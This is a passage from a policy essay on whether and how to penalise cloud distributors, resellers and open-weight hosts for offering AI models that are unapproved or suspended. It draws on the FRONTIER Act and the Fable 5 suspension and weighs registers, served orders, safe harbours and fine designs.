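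*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give developers only some protection against provisional orders. If a developer asked for a hearing on one, the Commerce Secretary would have to decide within 30 days and show adequate evidence. But until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only claims that the law was unconstitutional.

In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) recommended relying on existing law, such as fraud and consumer protection, and avoiding AI-specific regimes. Those laws mostly apply after someone has done harm, so they would be a poor way to stop a model that might soon help with an attack.

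The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the Trump administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best". It also argued that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, and a federal court agreed on August 27, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). EFF does not oppose all regulation, since it also criticised the administration for cutting back rules on serious threats. The court's ruling is a good reason to let sellers challenge orders. Otherwise, officials with a grudge against a developer could pressure its distributors, who might give in.

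Cloud companies' wishes are harder to determine. Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* reported that in 2025 NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, urged New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. Amazon and Google also develop models, so NetChoice's opposition to duties on developers does not show what they would accept as sellers. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others formed an alliance that month to build and share open tools. This suggests they would resist heavy duties on open models.

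### Foreign developers, small sellers and large clouds

The best argument for penalising sellers remains that a foreign developer may be out of the government's reach.

Critics reply that customers will switch to other models. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* noted that two Chinese developers released capable open models around the time of the Fable 5 suspension. Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. The piece conceded that this did not prove that these models matched Mythos, and that a control could still delay access to such capabilities. A delay of a few weeks might be valuable if software companies used it to fix vulnerabilities, but that would not justify an indefinite ban.

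A public register would make sellers less likely to drop lawful models as a precaution, and it could be short if it covered only the largest models. Mondaq reports that only a handful exceed 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. However, compressed copies and updates would add many more entries.

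Small resellers could afford to check such a list. Verifying every customer's nationality or testing every supplier's answers would cost them much more, and a firm that cannot afford to comply may ignore the rule if enforcement looks unlikely. This is a reason to require only the list check.

Penalties might also give the big cloud companies more power. Their lawyers could obtain guarantees that a small host could not, and the companies might turn away little-known developers to avoid trouble. If the law required sellers to refuse only models that the regulator had named or that lacked a listed approval, sellers could not plausibly cite the law as a reason for refusing anyone else. Exempting sellers would not remove the problem because, as Williams and colleagues warned, duties on original developers could lead them to ban modifications outright and monitor their customers more closely.

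### When the seller is also an investor

Amazon had a conflict of interest in the Fable 5 suspension because it invests in Anthropic and sells its models but also develops competing ones. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the Thursday night before the order to share its findings, and that at least five other companies raised concerns. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

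Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. Whether or not she was right, a regulator that receives such a report should independently test the claim and, when it publishes its decision, disclose the commercial interests of whoever submitted the report.

A distributor that profits from a model may also be slow to stop selling it. An order that binds every distributor deals with both temptations, because neither a rival nor an investor can decide whether the model stays on sale.

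Customers can also lose a service overnight. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, called the shutdown a warning for companies that depend on such models. The disruption was milder for customers who had a substitute. GitHub (2026), Microsoft's software-development platform, suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant the same day and apologised, but kept the other Claude models available.

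### What should trigger the duty?

Sellers should face penalties for offering a model that was never approved if it is not on a public register. For a suspended model, penalties should depend on an order that the regulator serves on each known cloud company and publishes for everyone else. The regulator could keep its evidence secret, but sellers would need to know the model's name, its exact version and the deadline for complying.

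The FRONTIER Act contains neither trigger. Large developers could not deploy a frontier model without a current yearly disclosure statement, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of those that had filed. A seller could use the list to check whether a developer had filed, but not whether a particular version of Alder was lawful.

The bill usefully defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, without limiting this to the model's developer. If lawmakers added that no person may deploy a suspended model, the ban would cover cloud distributors, resellers and hosts that run open weights.

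Penalties would also require a careful definition of "model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes a narrow definition that covers only the trained parameters and their architecture, and recommends separate provisions for anything else. Under that definition, a new safety filter does not change the model. If the government approves the model Alder only because of its filter, the register of approved models has to list the filter as well.

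### How much should a seller have to know?

A seller should be liable for offering an unapproved model if it should have known that the model lacked approval, and any seller that never checked the register should have known. For a suspension, the law could require actual notice until one working day after the regulator publishes the order, and presume notice from then on, so that a firm could not avoid liability by refusing to read the order.

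Download hubs deserve more protection than firms that run the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that notice-based safe harbours in internet law assume that a platform hosts other people's material. That assumption is harder to defend when the platform's own AI generates the material. The law can therefore reasonably expect a cloud company that runs Alder to keep track of the model.

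Resellers need a safe harbour because they can rarely see further up the supply chain than their own supplier. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research on this limit, known as the "accountability horizon". The safe harbour could follow the guaranty in US medicines law. A reseller would be protected if it had a signed assurance from a domestic supplier, checked the register for the version named in the assurance, and kept records of both. It would lose this protection if it ignored an official notice or clear evidence that the assurance was false. Whoever signed a false assurance would be penalised instead.

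### How quickly must a seller stop?

The June suspension gives some idea of how quickly a seller can withdraw a model. An official phoned Anthropic at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) timestamps AWS's notice at 9:26 pm Eastern time, about four hours after the written order. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

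A large cloud company could probably comply within a few hours of receiving an urgent order. A small reseller might need until the next working day, but its supplier would normally have cut off its access to the model by then. The FRONTIER Act requires every emergency order to include a timeline for compliance, and Congress could require a separate timeline for distributors.

Most problems would be less urgent. If Alder's approval lapsed because its developer filed a form late, sellers could stop accepting new customers at once and give existing ones 30 or 60 days to switch. This would leave an unapproved model running for weeks, so the regulator should allow this delay only if it has found no immediate danger.

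### Setting the fine

A flat maximum fine can be too harsh on small sellers. The FRONTIER Act's limit of $10 million a day is about ten times what all the cloud companies together earned in daily commission on Claude in 2025. That is large enough to matter to them, but a two-person reseller could never pay it. A fine based on worldwide turnover can instead be too harsh on large companies. At 3%, a company with $400 billion in turnover could owe $12 billion over a model that earned it $1 million, and it might stop offering any model it had doubts about.

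Scaling the fine to sales of the model is fairer. For example, a seller with a 50% chance of having to pay should be deterred by a daily fine of more than twice what it makes from Alder in a day. The government would need a minimum fine for hosts that charge nothing, and a much higher maximum for sellers that knowingly defy an order. But someone has to audit sales of each model, and a seller could hide them by bundling Alder with other products.

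### Exceptions and ordinary users

An emergency order might itself do harm if it cut off a tool that hospitals or security teams were using. In June, Commerce took two weeks to let approved organisations back onto Mythos 5. A law could avoid this delay by letting the regulator name exempt customers in the order itself. Sellers could apply the exemption only if they knew who their customers were. Most resellers don't, so they would have to stop selling to everyone.

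The regulator might also be able to order something short of a shutdown. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have controls that can slow a system or disable particular capabilities, and to preserve model weights. An order to sellers should likewise require them to stop serving Alder but keep their copy, since investigators may need it.

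Firms that use Alder only for their own work should be exempt because they don't offer it to anyone. Product makers are a harder case. If another company runs the model, cutting off that company also stops the product, so the law could cover only those product makers that run their own copy for outside users or buy access from a foreign supplier the regulator cannot reach. Exempting internal use would, however, let a company with its own copy keep using a dangerous model unless a separate rule on use prevented it.

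### Three cases

The table applies four designs to three sellers of Alder. The last design combines a register, orders served on sellers, deadlines and a guaranty-based safe harbour.

| Design | Cloud distributor an hour after a suspension order | Reseller misled about its model | Host that ignores a notice about open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the developer only | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
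| FRONTIER Act's clause on outsiders | Penalty only if it knows of the order, acts in concert with the developer and has missed the deadline | No penalty | Probably none, if it is independent of the developer |
| Strict liability for every seller | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Register, served orders and safe harbour | No penalty until its own deadline passes | No penalty with a valid guaranty and records | Penalty once the deadline passes |

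Suppose the government suspends Alder at 5 pm and a cloud distributor is still running it at 6 pm. Strict liability would punish the distributor for disobeying an order it may not have seen, and would not make it act before it learned of the order. The combined design is the most defensible here, because the regulator would serve the order on the distributor directly and fine it only if it missed a deadline of perhaps four hours. Someone could still use Alder for an attack during those hours. The regulator would also need emergency contacts at every large cloud company and staff to answer questions at night.

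In the second case, a reseller pays for an approved model but its supplier secretly provides Alder instead. The reseller has a guaranty, has checked the register and has seen no warning signs. Fining it would achieve little, so the supplier that signed the false guaranty should pay. However, the reseller's customers may use an unapproved model for months, and the reseller has little reason to pay for tests that might reveal the switch, so the regulator would have to do some testing itself. Requiring a domestic guaranty could also discourage resellers from offering harmless foreign models.

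In the third case, a host receives a notice that names a particular file of Alder's weights and gives its cryptographic fingerprint, but the host leaves the file online. Strict liability would cover this host, but it would also punish hosts that had never heard of the order. Penalising the host for ignoring the notice is easier to defend, provided the host can appeal quickly.

The host might also run the model. In July, Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) released a letter questioning what Hugging Face was doing about deepfakes. According to the letter, researchers had found that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the site readily undressed a photograph of a clothed woman. Visitors can use such tools in a web browser, so Hugging Face offers direct access to working models as well as files. A notice about Alder should therefore cover both the download and any tool that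 runs the model.

The host could easily find exact copies, but the regulator should have to identify each altered copy, so that the host does not delete every model that resembles Alder. Congress would also have to exempt the rule from Section 230 and defend it against free-speech challenges. Even if the host complied, people would keep using copies they had already downloaded, so the fine would achieve less than it would against a closed model.
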